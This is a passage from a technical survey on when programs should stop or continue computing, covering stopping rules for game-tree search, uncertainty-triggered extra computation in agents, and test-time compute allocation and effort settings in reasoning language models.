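The scores support the two-stage plan more than the features. With five goals, the new method scored 206.45, the original 204.37 and a two-stage version of the plain one-step rule 206.57. The differences were not statistically significant, and the perfect-information features added nothing measurable on these maps. The rewards varied most at the goals, so a single look at a goal could often change the choice.

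The two-stage plan can do poorly on a second kind of map, where every route to a goal passed through a place with a 10% chance of losing 1,500 points. A program that could not reconsider its goal averaged −80, one that could averaged 51, and the original method, which planned everything at once, averaged 39. People who watched demonstrations of the discovered strategies made better plans than people who practised alone, scoring 204 points per round against 177 on a large map of the first kind.

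Heindrich, Consul and Lieder (2023), in *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments*, dropped the perfect-information features entirely. In their maps, each look at a place gives a noisy reading and the program can look again as often as it likes. They calculate the chance p that the next reading changes the planned route and the average gain g if it does, and predict

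(1 − w)·p·g − w·c

In the earlier example with a = 0.6, m = 0.5 and s = 0.2, p is 0.309 and g is 0.128, and their product is 0.040, as before. The single weight w replaces the other features. At w = 0.5 the rule is the ordinary one-step rule, and at w = 0.2 it continues as if computation had a quarter of its real cost. This discount offsets the one-step rule's tendency to stop too soon, but it can help only when the one-step gain is above zero, as it always is with normal distributions. For options A and B that gain is exactly zero, so no discount would start the search.

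With five goals and a cost of 0.05 per look, this rule averaged 223.8 points. A version of the one-step rule that rounds every possible reading to one of four values averaged 218.5, and a tree search over future computations with 5,000 steps per choice averaged 220.9. At a cost of 1, the three were within about 1% of each other. They differed more in speed. The new rule took 0.03 seconds per choice, the rounded one 4.89 and the tree search 14.19. *Discovering the curriculum with AI* (2024) applies the approach to project selection, where people tend to avoid the recommended procedures because they are tedious.

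### Features learned from search statistics

Hand-made features need a model of what a computation will return. A program without such a model can learn features from the statistics its search already keeps. Lan, Tsai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Stop*, did this for programs that combine a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. In more than 62% of positions on the full-sized Go board, a search of 6,400 simulations ended with the move the program had favored from the first simulation, so there was a lot of computation to save.

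A second network predicts whether stopping the search now is risky. A search counts as uncertain after n simulations if, at that point or any later one, the program would pick a move noticeably worse than the best one, judging moves by their values at the end of the full search. The network reads the board and seven numbers for each possible move: the playing network's initial probability for the move; the move's share of the simulations so far, its average result and the standard deviation of its results; and the same three statistics for the most recent half of the search.

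The most recent half of the simulations can show that the leading move is about to change. Suppose move A received 70% of the first 200 simulations and move B received 30%, and after 400 simulations A has 50% of the total and B has 45%. A still leads, but it received only 30% of the last 200 simulations, while B received 60%. If that continues, B will take the lead after about 67 more simulations.

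Lan and colleagues deliberately left the number of simulations out of the inputs because they wanted to use a single network throughout. Had they included it, a network trained on searches at 160 simulations would have received unfamiliar values at 800.

The method was tested in NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are illegal, against a program that always ran 1,600 simulations per move. A win rate near 50% means that skipping simulations did little harm.

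| Program | Average simulations per move | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Check the position before searching | 801 | 49% |
| The same, plus a check at 800 simulations | 591 | 48.5% |
| The same, plus the STOP rule | 555 | 48.5% |
| Ordinary search plus the STOP rule | 964 | just over 48% |

STOP, an older rule, ends a search once the second-best move could not catch up even if it received every remaining simulation. It uses only the gap in simulations and the remaining budget, and it can never stop a search before half the budget is used. Learned features saved many more simulations. When Lan and colleagues raised the maximum to 4,000 simulations, the program averaged 1,584 and won 61.4% of its games against a program that always used 1,600. In 9×9 Go, with untuned thresholds, a check during the search cut the simulations to about 70% while the program still won more than 46.5% of games.

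These figures are simulation counts, so they leave out the time spent on the checks. The checking network has the same depth as the playing network but about one and a half times its width, so one check takes roughly as much computation as two or three simulations. Checking two or three times in a long search adds almost no computation, but checking after every simulation would take more computation than the search itself. Lan and colleagues space their checks further apart as the search goes on.

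The learned predictor also can't learn where the full search is wrong, because its labels are based on treating the full search's result as correct.

Jin and colleagues use a learned predictor at a finer scale. Their robot planner uses a neural network to simulate the results of its actions and can refine each simulated step up to four times. A small predictor uses the network's internal state to determine whether to refine the step again. They train the predictor on whether another refinement reduces the error in the simulated result, using this reduction as a proxy for a gain in decision quality.

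On the five tasks Jin and colleagues tested, refining every step four times never beat refining once, and on three it did worse. On a reaching task, the success rate was 84.0% with one refinement and 82.7% with four. The predictor averaged 1.00 to 1.26 refinements per step and beat the best fixed number of refinements on four tasks, by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points. But each rate comes from 150 attempts, with a sampling error of about 3 points, and Jin and colleagues chose the stopping threshold after seeing the results. The predictor's advantage may therefore be smaller than reported, or absent.

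### When a feature changes sign

A predictor trained in one setting can fail in another even if it uses the same features, and not only by losing accuracy. *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that use a language model to choose actions one at a time. At any step, such an agent can take the model's first choice or do extra computation, such as trying several candidate actions and adopting the one that seems best. Many programs do the extra computation when the model is uncertain, as measured by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words.

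Li and colleagues measured the gain from extra computation by running from the same state with and without it and comparing the final results. They then correlated the gain with entropy, a measure of uncertainty, for three language models. If higher uncertainty always meant a larger gain, every correlation would be positive.

| Task | Qwen3 | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | −0.327 | 0.184 | −0.346 |
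| Checking facts (FEVER) | −0.119 | −0.156 | 0.428 |
| Writing code (APPS) | 0.317 | −0.024 | −0.249 |
| Shopping on a simulated website (WebShop) | 0.133 | 0.335 | 0.287 |

Every value except −0.024 is statistically significant. The sign stays the same throughout only on the shopping task, and on the other three tasks, changing the language model alone can reverse it.

They explain the reversals with a model of two kinds of state. In some states the agent is uncertain because several actions look workable, and trying them out reveals the best one. There, more uncertainty means a larger gain. In others it is uncertain because it lacks information or has misread the situation. The trials then start from the same faulty picture and can make things worse, so more uncertainty means a larger loss. Let β be the strength of the positive relationship, α the strength of the negative one, and p the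 share of states where the agent lacks a sound basis for trying things out. The overall correlation is then roughly

β − (α + β)·p

The correlation is zero when p = β/(α + β). With β = 0.6 and α = 0.4, it changes sign at p = 0.6, so a task with p = 0.3 has a correlation of 0.3 and one with p = 0.8 has a correlation of −0.2. Changing the language model changes p, because one model may have learned a fact that another has to look up. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The reversal also means that no function of uncertainty alone can work in every setting, since the right decision can be opposite in two states with the same uncertainty.

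Li and colleagues tested the explanation in three ways. The first was to compare early and late steps of a task. An agent settles its open choices as it works, so uncertainty late in a task should come more often from missing information, and the correlation should fall. On HotpotQA it fell from −0.176 in early steps to −0.437 in late ones, and on the shopping task an early correlation of 0.285 later disappeared.

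Li and colleagues then changed the available information directly. When they gave the agent the correct evidence at the start of each HotpotQA question, the correlation between entropy and gain rose from −0.041 to 0.311, as their model predicts. When they restricted the evidence instead, the correlation should have fallen, but it rose to 0.119. The number of steps taken so far became a stronger predictor under restriction, which they count in the model's favour, but the entropy result conflicts with its central formula. The starting value of −0.041 is also far from the −0.327 they measured for the same task and language model elsewhere in the paper.

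The last test checked whether the best feature for each task matches the kind of state that dominates it. On the tasks where missing information seemed to dominate, the best feature was the number of steps taken, which tracks how much the agent has learned. But it was also the best feature on the coding task, which is classified as the opposite kind, so this test does little to separate the two-source explanation from others. The reversals are well documented, but the evidence for that explanation is mixed.

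Their method, DIAL, learns the sign for each combination of task and language model instead of assuming it. During training, it decides by coin toss when to run the extra computation, which avoids the selection bias described earlier. DIAL then fits a simple linear classifier to features such as entropy, the number of steps taken and the number of available actions, along with features that a language model proposes for the task. It penalises large weights so that unhelpful features drop out.

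The linear classifier had the highest success rate in 16 of 18 combinations against six methods with fixed rules. When Li and colleagues reversed only the signs of its weights for Qwen3, its success rate on FEVER fell from 49.8% to 13.0%, below the 37.0% of an agent that did no extra computation. The reversed classifier separated the states just as well, but it selected those where extra computation was harmful. Replacing the linear classifier with a more flexible neural network gained less than one point on HotpotQA with the right sign, and with the wrong sign the network did even worse than the linear classifier.

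Extra computation can lower quality here because the agent always adopts the action its trials favour, even when the trials are misleading. This differs from the previous section, which argued that a sound searcher never expects to lose. DIAL did not remove the problem. On Plancraft, a crafting task modelled on Minecraft, Qwen3 succeeded 29.8% of the time with no extra computation and 23.3% with DIAL, the best of the methods that compute.

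High uncertainty can consistently predict a gain from further computation when that computation is reliable everywhere. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a controller for navigation and motion tasks that chooses at each point between a fast neural network and a slower planner. The network does well only in situations like those it trained on, while the planner finds good actions from any state, so high uncertainty in the network always counts in favour of planning. The controller measures this uncertainty by how much several copies of the network disagree. It also takes as input the distance to the goal, its own previous choice, and a short history of these two and the uncertainty. Removing inputs one at a time showed that the uncertainty and the history mattered most.

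Labiosa and Hanna did not give the controller the raw state of the environment, because with it the controller would misjudge unfamiliar situations just as the fast network does. Disagreement between the copies also stays informative as the network improves. As they trained the network further on the planner's solutions, its uncertainty fell in more and more situations, and the controller used the fast network alone more often.

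## Estimating the value of further reasoning in language models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes time and money to produce. Like a chess program, it must choose whether to keep computing or stop. At any point it can continue its current text, start afresh and sample another answer, or give the answer it has. Its belief state is the text so far.

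Few of the earlier methods carry over to language models. Nobody has a probability density for how the next thousand tokens will change an answer, so the integrals don't apply. Simulating the change would require generating those tokens, which is the computation whose value is to be estimated. Performance profiles need a quality score for partial results, and a half-finished argument has no obvious one. Researchers have therefore mostly estimated the value of further reasoning by learning from observed gains.

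*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) measures how far models fall short of an ideal reasoner. On problems with a checkable answer, the ideal reasoner is always right, so the shortfall is the error rate. The paper finds that longer reasoning reduces the error rate on average, with diminishing returns beyond a certain length, but results on individual questions differ greatly from that average.

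### What one more sample is worth

The simplest case is a program that samples several complete answers and can recognise a right one, for example by running code against tests. Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, call the gross gain from one more sample its marginal reward. If each answer is right with probability θ, independently of the others, then at least one of b answers is right with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ᵇ. After b samples, the next one adds

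θ(1 − θ)ᵇ

The gain from another sample is the chance that all the earlier answers were wrong, multiplied by the chance that the new one is right. The table shows this gain for successive samples on three questions.

| Sample | Easy (θ = 0.9) | Middling (θ = 0.3) | Very hard (θ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.020 |
| 2nd | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.020 |
| 3rd | 0.009 | 0.147 | 0.019 |
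| 7th | 0.000 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| 8th | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

With nine samples in total, drawing three for each of the three questions gives 1.71 correct answers on average. Drawing two for the easy question, seven for the medium one and none for the very hard one gives 1.91.

The last sample in the better plan gains 0.035, and the best one left out would gain 0.025. If the program took only samples that gain more than 0.03, it could treat each question separately and arrive at the same plan. Economists call such a threshold a shadow price. It depends on what the other questions would gain from the same sample, so nobody can work it out from one question alone.

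A program that checks each answer as it arrives can stop at the first success and use each failure to update its estimate of the success rate. If it starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, its estimate after f failures is 1/(f + 2), so at a price of 0.03 per sample it should give up after 32 failures. The one-step rule is optimal here because the estimate can only fall while the program is still sampling.

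Often no checker exists, and the program takes a majority vote among the model's answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Two votes, with a coin toss to break ties, are right 60% of the time, so the second vote doesn't improve accuracy. A third raises accuracy to 64.8%. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, three votes lower accuracy to 35.2%, so extra computation can have a negative gain here too.

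### Predicting the gain from the question

θ isn't known in advance, and measuring it can take more samples than the program was meant to use. Damani and colleagues instead trained a predictor. For maths, they drew 128 answers to each training question, counted the right ones, and fine-tuned a copy of the language model to predict the success rate from the question alone. The program then gives each sample to the question with the largest predicted gain.

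On maths problems, allocating samples by predicted gain matched an equal split while using 25% to 50% fewer samples, when the average budget was eight samples or more. On programming problems it did better than an equal split at small budgets and worse at large ones. Half of the programming problems had a success rate of zero. If the predictor puts one of these at 1%, the predicted gain from each extra sample shrinks so slowly that the method gives it more than 120 samples before giving a fourteenth to a problem predicted at 30%. Damani and colleagues avoided this by sorting questions into groups by predicted success and giving every question in a group the same budget, which put the impossible problems in a group with the nearly impossible ones. This version always beat the equal split on programming.

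In ordinary chat the saving was at most 10%, but it rose to between 25% and 40% on a test set that kept only the questions where answer quality varied most or least. A predictor was also used to choose between a weak model and a strong one. This approach matched the strong model while calling it for 50% to 75% of queries, and sometimes beat it, because the weak model's answer is occasionally better. The maths results assume a checker that knows the right answer, so they show what good allocation saves when recognising a right answer takes no computation.

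Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, used majority votes instead of a checker. They collected 48 answers to each of 200 competition maths problems and found, for each problem, which of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 votes gave the highest accuracy after subtracting a penalty per sample. They adjusted the penalty until the average number of samples met the budget. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the best number of votes from 16 features, such as the question's length and number of fractions.

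With DeepSeek-V3 and an average budget of three samples, the classifier's allocation gave the right answer 57.5% of the time, against 51.7% for a fixed number of votes. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because three votes was not an option for the fixed method. It used two, which did no better than one (51.7% against 51.8%), as the example above would suggest. Allocating the same budget at random reached 53.4%, about four points below the classifier.

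Zhai and colleagues also give 58.6% as the ceiling for perfect allocation. But 48 answers can be split into only three separate votes of 16, so the accuracy figures behind that ceiling are rough. Picking the best of five rough figures for each question inflates the ceiling, just as noise inflated the simulated gains earlier.

### Training on the rise in the right answer's probability

Damani and Zhai leave the language model as it is and control it from outside. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, used the value of computation to train the model itself. They treat a whole chain of reasoning as one computation and give it the reward

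log P(right answer | question, reasoning) − log P(right answer | question) − γ × (tokens of reasoning)

If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 before reasoning and 0.8 after, the first two terms come to log 4, or 1.39. The last term is a penalty for the tokens used. The model calculates these probabilities itself, so the method needs no separate judge.

For each training question, the model writes four chains. The trainer discards those with a below-average reward, and can also discard any that reach a wrong answer. It then fine-tunes the model on the rest. The whole process runs five times.

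The second term, the probability of the right answer without reasoning, is the same for all four chains, so it cancels when each chain is compared with the average. The training signal therefore doesn't depend on whether reasoning was better than answering at once. It favors whichever chains did best for their length, even on a question where none of the four was worth its length. The model can still learn to write less on easy questions, because short chains succeed there.

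The penalty for length is also large. De Sabbata and colleagues set γ to 0.1. If that applies to every token, as in the formula, a chain that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 earns 0.59 more reward before the penalty than one that gives it 0.5, and six extra tokens cancel this advantage. Typical chains in their experiments had 150 tokens or more. Among chains that reach the right answer, the reward therefore mostly selects the shortest.

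The experiments used two small Llama models, trained on questions about grade-school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. The main comparison is with STaR, an earlier method that trains on any reasoning chain that reaches the right answer.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Worked examples in the prompt | 34.8% | 262 |
| Llama 3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
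| Llama 3B | De Sabbata and colleagues | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 8B | Worked examples in the prompt | 56.4% | 254 |
| Llama 8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama 8B | De Sabbata and colleagues | 63.5% | 146 |

The accuracies have a margin of error of about two points, so the gains over STaR could be chance, but the savings in tokens are too large for that. To see whether the models had learned to adapt the length of their reasoning to the question or just to write less, De Sabbata and colleagues separated the questions that a model could answer without reasoning from those it couldn't. Training widened the difference in reasoning length between the two groups, with reasoning up to 50.3% shorter on the easy questions.

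Calculating the signal during training requires a right answer, or at least a reference answer. Once trained, the model no longer calculates the signal and relies on habits learned from similar questions. Those habits are a weak guide for a research plan or business advice, where nobody has written down the answer.

Using the model's final answer in place of the correct one can reward reasoning that makes the decision worse. Suppose the reasoning raises the probability of a wrong answer from 0.3 to 0.95, and the model then gives that answer. Measured against it, the reasoning earns 1.15 before the token penalty. Training on this signal would teach the model to become more confident in its answers whether or not they are correct.

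### Judging a problem before starting

A program that could predict how much computation a problem needs could skip the ones it has no hope of solving. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to do this on tests of three maths problems. The model sees all three problems at once, must answer them in order, and has a fixed number of tokens for the whole test.

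Before each problem, the model writes a label predicting whether it will use under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or will skip the problem. Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, labelled by the number of tokens each had used. If repeated attempts at a problem all failed, the label was "skip". They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on whole papers of problems, giving it a point for each problem only if its answer was right and its label matched the number of tokens it used.

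They trained it with 1,024 tokens per paper and tested it with 1,024 and with 512. The table gives average scores out of three. "Hard first" means the harder problems come early in the paper.

| Version | Mixed order, 1,024 | Hard first, 1,024 | Mixed order, 512 | Hard first, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Both training stages, no cost labels | 1.21 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
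| Both training stages, cost labels | 1.13 | 1.12 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

With half the tokens, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model beat every other model tested, including the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 0.88 and 0.49. But most of the improvement came without any cost prediction. Practice on papers with a shared budget alone doubled the score at 1,024 tokens, and adding the labels lowered it a little. The labels helped only when the budget was tighter than in training.

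The labels matched the computation actually used 87% to 92% of the time. However, they predict how much computation a problem will take, and only the option to skip involves judging whether the problem is worth attempting. Zhao and colleagues note that a skip is final. The model can't use fifty tokens on a doubtful problem before deciding whether to skip it, though the difficulty is often clear by then.

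### Reassessing along the way

A program that re-estimates the value of further reasoning as the model works can use what the model has found so far. The common rule is to stop once the model's confidence in its current answer passes a threshold. *OS-Pruner* (2026) proves that the best fixed threshold can fall short of the optimal rule by an arbitrarily large amount, even when the program knows exactly how likely the current answer is to be right.

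Suppose another stretch of reasoning carries a penalty of 0.02. On one question the model is 50% sure, and more reasoning would change nothing. On another it is 85% sure, and one more check would bring it to 99%. It should stop on the first and continue on the second, but any confidence threshold that stops the first also stops the second. OS-Pruner therefore learns to use the state of the argument to estimate the value of continuing.

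Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MetaCtrl*, trained a separate model of 4 billion parameters to control another model's reasoning. After each paragraph, the controller reads the text so far and picks one of four actions: let the reasoner continue, prompt it to be more concise, prompt it to skip to the necessary steps, or prompt it to conclude. The controller never supplies any part of the solution, and the reasoner's parameters stay fixed.

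The controller learns by reinforcement from the final result. A wrong answer gets a reward of −1, and a right one gets 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.5, which is largest for the shortest correct attempt at the same question. If continuing to the maximum length would be right 90% of the time, the expected reward is 0.8, with no bonus. Stopping now with the full bonus has the same expected reward if the current answer is right 72% of the time. In this case, the controller can learn to give up as much as 18 percentage points of accuracy for the largest saving in time, and less for a smaller saving.

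On four maths and science benchmarks, the accuracy of the reasoner used in training rose from 53.3% to 59.0% while it wrote 47.3% less. Wen and colleagues also attached the same controller to models it had not been trained with. Qwen3-14B improved from 71.0% to 74.1% with 53.7% fewer tokens, and a 32-billion-parameter model stayed at about 62% with 45.6% fewer. Some individual gains are small. On the 2024 AIME, a maths competition with 30 problems, the improvement from 50.0% to 56.7% amounts to two more problems solved.

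The balance of rewards matters a great deal. When Wen and colleagues doubled the bonus for brevity, accuracy on a standard set of 500 maths problems fell from 88.0% to 82.0%, below the reasoner's 85.2% without a controller. Of the five settings they tried, only the default improved accuracy on every benchmark.

Large general-purpose models were also tested as the controller, without training. GPT-5.6-Luna cut the text on the 500 maths problems by 53.6%, but accuracy fell to 76.4%. The most accurate of these models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reached 84.6%. Before training, the small controller also rushed the reasoner too much, telling it to hurry at 87% of its decisions on the hardest problems. After training, it let the reasoner continue at 77% of them.

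Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, train a stopping rule on whether the action an agent would choose after part of its reasoning matches the one it chooses after all of it, as a substitute for whether the action is correct. On a simulated shopping website, an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B used 42% fewer reasoning tokens with similar success. Like the Go program that treated the result of its full search as correct, this method can't learn to stop before the reasoning goes wrong.

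### Choosing an agent's next piece of work

An agent that works on a task for hours has wider choices than whether to write another paragraph. It can start a new attempt, repair an old one or have a result checked. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built the Meta-Reasoning Agent, in which one part, the controller, assigns work and other parts, the workers, carry it out. The controller repeats four stages:

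1. *Assess.* It updates a short written account of what the workers have established.
2. *Propose.* It lists possible next pieces of work, without being given the remaining budget, so that expensive ideas get onto the list.
3. *Evaluate.* It weighs each proposal against the budget that remains.
4. *Dispatch.* It writes the instructions and chooses which earlier results each worker will see, or it stops and submits an answer.

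If a proof looks sound except for one unchecked lemma, checking that lemma may be worth more than a second full attempt, and a failed check would change the plan for the next round. In the third stage, the agent estimates the value of computation in words. Dahal and colleagues prompt the model to judge which option is worth the computation it requires, with no formula and no training on observed gains.

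They compared it with a direct-control agent, which has the same workers but picks each action in a single step from its full history. Each could make up to 100 model calls per problem on reasoning tests and 1,200 on ProgramBench, where the agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour. The controller's own calls counted towards the limit.

The Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher in all twelve pairings of three models and four benchmarks, and its average gain on each benchmark was between 3.6 and 4.2 points. Individual gains ranged from 0.4 to 9.2 points, and one gain of 2.5 points amounts to three tasks out of 120. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, the agent scored 71.5%, compared with 63.7% for direct control and 58.0% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

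Some of that margin may come from making more calls. With GPT-5.5, direct control stopped after about 18% of its allowed calls, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used nearly all of its own. With Anthropic's Opus 4.8, though, more calls alone didn't close the gap. Direct control doubled its calls from 376 to 768 as the limit rose, but gained only 2.6 points.

Deliberation about what to do next is also worthwhile only if its benefit outweighs the computation it uses. With a limit of 400 calls, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the four stages and 62.7% without them. With a limit of 1,200 calls, it scored 67.2% with them and 65.3% without them. Dahal and colleagues tested the design as a whole, so their results don't show how much the evaluation stage contributes.

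They also distinguished runs that never found the right answer from runs that found it but submitted something else. The workers' confidence in their own output was a poor guide to whether it was correct. On olympiad proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, it ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, while the controller's verdicts did so 88% of the time. The final choice among candidates improved with some models but not with others.

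### Whether models ration their own effort

All these methods add something to the model, whereas Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested what reasoning models do unaided when several questions share one token budget. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 maths problems with their point values shown, and the model could answer in any order, skip questions and come back to them. Fan and colleagues built 50 exams of each length and ran seven models on them: two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of Qwen3, and the Flash and Pro versions of DeepSeek-V4.

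The models mostly worked through the questions in order until the tokens ran out. The table's second column shows the correlation between a question's place in the exam and the tokens it received. The third column covers the five smaller models. The last column compares the models' scores with what they got when each question had its own equal share of the budget.

| Questions | Correlation of effort with position | Questions seriously attempted | Score against an equal split |
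|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 80% | +2.6 points |
| 10 | −0.38 | 61% | −0.4 points |
| 20 | −0.48 | 40% | −5.0 points |

With 20 questions, all seven models did worse than an equal split of tokens, which requires no judgement. Point values had almost no influence on effort, with correlations between 0.00 and 0.11. Models gave harder questions more tokens, but this effect faded as the exams got longer. Fan and colleagues think models react to difficulty while working on a question and don't plan for it.

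They then asked whether the models had picked the right questions. For every question they estimated points per token, using the number of tokens the model had needed when it worked on that question alone with a generous limit. With 10 questions, the ones a model worked on overlapped by 59% with those that had the most estimated points per token, exactly what chance would give, and by 76% with the first ones on the page. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even with the generous limit. A single solo attempt is a noisy measure of the tokens a question needs, and this noise pulls the 59% figure towards chance, but it can't explain why the models tended to work on the questions at the top of the page.

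Answering questions in the order they appear can lower a model's score. Working down the page was close to ideal when easy questions carried the most points and came first. When Fan and colleagues put the hard, low-value questions first, the two DeepSeek-V4 models still answered in page order, and their scores dropped by 16 to 19 points.

Prompting helped a little. Instructing the smaller models to plan their budget raised the share of questions they attempted in the longest exams from 40% to 54%. The instruction spread tokens more evenly but did not change the models' priorities, and the link between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. A hint that questions could be skipped raised coverage about half as much, and a hint to recheck answers did not help.

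Other evidence is more favorable to built-in control. *Settle* (2026) trains a model to decide when to stop reasoning, without a separate controller, by producing a special token that ends the reasoning. The method finds the point in each recorded solution where the answer stops changing and trains the model to stop there, while keeping its other predictions close to the original. It scored 7.03 points higher than the same model with a limit of 4,096 tokens and used 6.8% fewer tokens.

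In the untrained model, the stopping token's score was almost useless for predicting whether a correct answer would last, but it became informative after training. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) extends this idea by training a single token, which determines whether the model starts a reasoning trace.

These results don't contradict the exam results, because they concern one question at a time. On a single question, the model has to recognise when its answer has settled, and a fixed penalty per token is enough. In an exam, it has to compare what a token would gain on this question with what it would gain on another, and ordinary training on single questions doesn't reward a model for making that comparison. Zhao and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model improved a great deal when trained on shared budgets, which suggests that practice can teach some of this. They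 trained it on only three problems at a time, in a fixed order, though it kept its lead on exams of four and five problems.

### Automatic effort in deployed systems

Developers have built decisions about when to reason further into their products. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, combined a fast model and a slower reasoning model with a router that chose between them for each request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router considers the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continuously trains the router on when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness.

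Of the signals available to a router that chooses between a fast and a slow model, only measured correctness reflects decision quality in the sense used here. Users switch models when they notice that a quick answer was inadequate, but not when they believe a wrong one. Preferences record what people like, which may not be what is correct. The router also lacks a record of what the slow model would have said about a question sent to the fast model, unless the user asks again.

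The launch went badly. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had expected a single new model, and many blamed the router for the poor performance developers complained about. OpenAI already planned to merge the two models into one.

Anthropic's developer page *Steering thinking* explains that Claude decides whether to think, and how much, for each request, while the developer can set a level of effort. Developers used to set a number of thinking tokens. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview reject such a number, and AWS's *Adaptive thinking* gives the same rule for Claude Sonnet 5. At the default effort level, high, the model almost always thinks. OpenAI and Google have similar effort settings, which FutureSearch, an AI company, lists as "reasoning.effort" and "thinking_level".

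Lowering a model's effort level works roughly like raising the price c in the formulas, because the model then behaves as if tokens were more expensive. Nobody states this price in units users could compare with the value of a right answer, so users have to find a suitable level by trial.

The effort setting also affects more than the length of the reasoning. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a guide for users of its coding agent, lists how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how far it goes before it checks in with the user. In a separate guide, Anthropic explains that Claude still adjusts how much work it does to suit each problem, and that the effort setting raises or lowers that amount. All of this work counts towards the user's usage limit, so someone with twenty tasks still has to decide which ones deserve the high setting.
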